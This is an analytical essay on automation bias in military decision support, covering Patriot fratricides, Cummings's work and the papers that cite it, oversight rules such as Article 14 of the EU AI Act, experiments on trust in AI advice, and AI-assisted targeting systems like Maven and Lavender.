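One difficulty would have faced even a well-trained crew with good software. Defense Science Board figures put about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in the same 30 days. As an illustration, suppose that the Patriot correctly classified all nine missiles and wrongly classified a friendly aircraft as a missile once in every 10,000 flights. That would produce 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1 false alarms, so the share of "hostile" symbols that were wrong would be:

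4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

The computer would have been right about 99.99% of friendly flights, yet nearly a third of its warnings would have been false. If it had been wrong about one friendly flight in 1,000, 82% of its warnings would have been false. The real number of false alarms is unknown, but Hawley counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among eleven engagements, or 18%.

These figures combine different kinds of warning. All nine enemy missiles were ballistic, but the Tornado appeared as an anti-radiation missile. Neither the Ministry of Defence nor the Defense Science Board mentions any real anti-radiation missiles, so a warning of one may have deserved much less trust than a ballistic-missile warning. Planners could have worked this out before the war, though a crew could hardly have done so in a minute.

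A crew might reasonably fire on a warning that they knew had a 31% chance of being false. Bertuccelli points out that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken launch would probably kill fewer than ten. But the crew would still have had good reason to use whatever time they had to check, and he notes that the simulators did not train them for false targets.

### Changes after the war

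After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to obtain this authorisation, so Hawley believes the rule effectively took the Patriot out of combat. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists technical changes, including satellite radio links for battalion command posts and better software for identifying and classifying aircraft. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every type of IFF failure.

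Hawley thought the Army's most important change was accepting that the system could be wrong. It added oversight to firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught soldiers to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found that the Army had not made training substantially longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of later software, crews kept making the same sorts of mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

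## How the paper's argument entered debates on human oversight of AI

In a 2006 article on accountability, Cummings extended her argument from error to responsibility. She cited the 2004 paper for the claim that automation bias is a particular problem when people face many options and have little time, then asked whether people who defer to a computer also feel less responsible for the result. She called the danger a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that an interface or automated recommendation puts between people and the harm they cause.

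One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a hospital system that helps doctors judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation, but if it is usually right, overworked staff may come to treat its output as the decision and tell themselves the computer turned off the life support. She also criticises a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because it could make planning an attack feel like a game.

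The evidence for a moral buffer is indirect. Cummings relies on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. She reports that 70% refused when they could see the victim and 35% when they could not. The 70% figure comes from a version in which participants had to hold the victim's hand on a shock plate. When the victim was merely in the same room, 60% refused. Distance mattered, but the participants had no computer advising them. An interview study she cites is more relevant because it suggested that 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. But students' answers in an interview are weak evidence of how an officer behaves at a weapon console.

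In 2006 Cummings still wanted designers to keep operators engaged, even if that meant more work for them. She later put more weight on testing the machine. In a 2019 article on autonomous weapons, she argued for "meaningful human certification" over the "meaningful human control" that many campaigners wanted. Certification means that people establish before deployment that a weapon performs well enough. This shift follows naturally from the 2004 paper. If operators cannot be relied on to catch a computer's mistakes, more of the checking has to happen before they use it.

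### Who cites the 2004 paper

At least four works by other authors cite the paper, and none of them takes up its design advice. CSET cites it, with the wrong year, for the distinction between omission and commission errors. CSET also credits it with a sentence about Patriot operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", but the paper does not contain that sentence.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, take the Patriot story from Cummings. They quote her definition only in a footnote, and base their own account mainly on work by Mosier and colleagues and by Parasuraman and Manzey. They divide automation bias into a weak form, in which people do not look at contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which they know about it and follow the computer anyway. They write that the Patriot operators obeyed the computer even though they had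 seen that it was unreliable. The British account of the Tornado's loss does not support this, because the crew's one check seemed to confirm the warning.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a mistaken approval is wrongful use of the system, rather than automation bias, if the operator had no reasonable chance to verify the recommendation. If Patriot crews had only ten seconds to veto a launch, as Cummings wrote, the shootdowns might not count as automation bias by this standard.

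*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites the paper only as an example of earlier research that left out AI, concentrated on aviation or used narrow samples. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 reprint for the common objection that decision aids can worsen people's cognitive biases. It argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. The same caution applies to using the 2004 paper today, because Cummings studied an aid that ranked missiles by fixed rules, and people may check a written summary from a language model quite differently.

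Some writers discuss the Patriot story without citing Cummings. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses it as a lesson for military AI, drawing on Hawley and the official inquiries. Horowitz and Kahn don't cite her either when they tell it. An author who links the Patriot to automation bias may therefore not have read the 2004 paper.

### Rules that name automation bias

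The same caution applies to laws and declarations. Psychologists were already using the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, so its use in these texts is not evidence that Cummings influenced the drafters.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Most high-risk systems originally had to comply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

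The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to train the people who use or approve the use of military AI. The training should help them understand the systems' capabilities and limitations and "mitigate the risk of automation bias" (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is not legally binding.

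The other text comes from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. Under its provisional version of May 2025, which creates no obligations, states would "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The group works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and had a mandate to report to the convention's review conference in 2026.

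The experiments support some of these measures more strongly than others. Skitka's results support the training in the Political Declaration more strongly than reminders to verify, so the awareness that Article 14 requires may achieve little unless something else changes how people check.

Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In 2006, by contrast, Cummings suggested involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people in groups tend to feel less responsible. Separate confirmation is important because a second person who knows that a colleague has already agreed may simply agree too. Giving Skitka's students a co-pilot did not significantly reduce their errors.

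### A veto without a check

One objection to rules like these is that a person with the power to stop a system may not provide a real check on it. Hawley saw this happen with the Patriot. For about 20 years, automated air-defence systems had to remain under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. In his experience, officials and developers considered the requirement met even if it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". He thinks people are very poor at watching a mostly reliable machine for long periods, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex one reliably.

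A 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Brookings quotes, found that the operator in the F/A-18 shootdown approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This finding is closer to Cummings's account than Central Command's or Hawley's version is. In the report's description, the operator gave approval rather than failing to use a veto, so requiring approval would not have helped if he gave it automatically.

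Tesla's Autopilot, a civilian example, requires the driver to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. According to CSET, the US road-safety regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role, and concluded that the design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts. Four months later, the regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked.

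The Army has since restricted the Patriot's automatic mode. Brookings reports that crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The restriction protects an aircraft only if the system classifies it as one. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the same errors could still lead to an automatic launch today.

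Human oversight still has some use, since operators do catch some errors, but a rule that requires only a person with a stop button is too weak. A better rule would require evidence that operators catch errors under realistic conditions. For example, testers could insert known mistakes during exercises and count how many get through.

### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Two recent experiments test how people use AI advice in a simple military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds in each of ten test rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

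In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. In their view, the least knowledgeable distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and the most knowledgeable trust it about the right amount.

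The 20%, 25% and 16% figures combine changes that were mistakes, because the advice was wrong, with changes that were improvements, because it was right, so they do not directly measure automation bias. The task was also very hard for most people. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to anyone who claimed to know more.

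In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time, they separated good advice from bad. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to identify the aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

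Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason. The first claim is plausible, because the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, although the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other.

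The reason for the gap between the cadets and the public is less certain. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, so the cadets had better reason to trust their own judgment. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who made the error, which weakens the idea that AI education protected the cadets. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality, sex and motivation, and took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many more people.

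The survey is also weak evidence about behavior in combat. Participants were not tired or in danger, their wrong answers could not kill anyone, and each worked alone for about 12 minutes. Participants always received advice before they could revise an answer, so the experiment could not measure omission errors. Cadets who resist bad advice in a classroom survey may behave differently as officers after months of using a system that is nearly always right.

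### The USS Vincennes and algorithm aversion

People can also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when there is reason to think it more reliable than their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 45% in both groups, but this figure looks much too high.

They define aversion as failing to switch to the AI's correct answer, and say that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. The numbers suggest otherwise. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which is roughly 519. The analysis includes 516 rounds, so it seems to cover nearly all of those with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed. The advice was right in about half, or 258, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these as aversion:

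229 ÷ 258 ≈ 89%

If the AI had contradicted the cadets in all 229 rounds, their first answer would have been wrong at least 89% of the time, which is hard to believe of people who got 77% right in practice. In many of the 229, the cadet was probably already right and the AI agreed. The problem does not explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, because they were probably right more often to begin with, which gave wrong advice more chances to mislead them.

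Kahn and colleagues illustrate algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Cummings used the same case in 2006 to criticise the display. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. Cummings pointed out that the display did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing, so the crew had to work this out during a battle by comparing readings taken at different times.

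In both accounts, the computer had the right information. The crew needed more trust in the system if they saw the correct answer and dismissed it, but a better display if they never took it in. CSET's description supports Cummings's account, because CSET writes that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". CSET also notes that later Navy research pointed to the interface and to confirmation bias. A crew expecting an attack may well have misread altitudes that they had to compare in their heads. The Vincennes is therefore a doubtful example of algorithm aversion.

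The USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 also shows that the status displays Cummings preferred help only if they present the fact that matters in a form people can use quickly. The Navy already favoured human judgment over automation on Aegis ships such as the Vincennes, and this did not prevent the shooting.

### Targeting software in 2026

Choosing targets is the most important current use of military decision support. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give commands information in minutes that once took hours or days, which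 helped it attack thousands of targets in a short time.

Much less is public about how people check the results. Kahn and colleagues give no figures for how long commanders spent on each target or how often they rejected one. The number of targets alone does not show how carefully people checked them. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, they would have about 14 minutes for each one. With 10,000 recommendations, they would have less than a minute and a half. Even 14 minutes would be little protection if the reviewers saw only the evidence that the software had selected.

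Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza, searched large databases to suggest people as targets. It is hard to establish how carefully analysts checked its suggestions. Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that analysts often approved them with minimal scrutiny, sometimes in a few seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such rapid approvals are probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

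Neither explanation mainly blames the individual analyst's psychology. If analysts had only seconds, even sceptical ones could not have checked properly. If commanders accepted a high risk of error, an analyst could have followed the rules carefully and still approved the wrong person.
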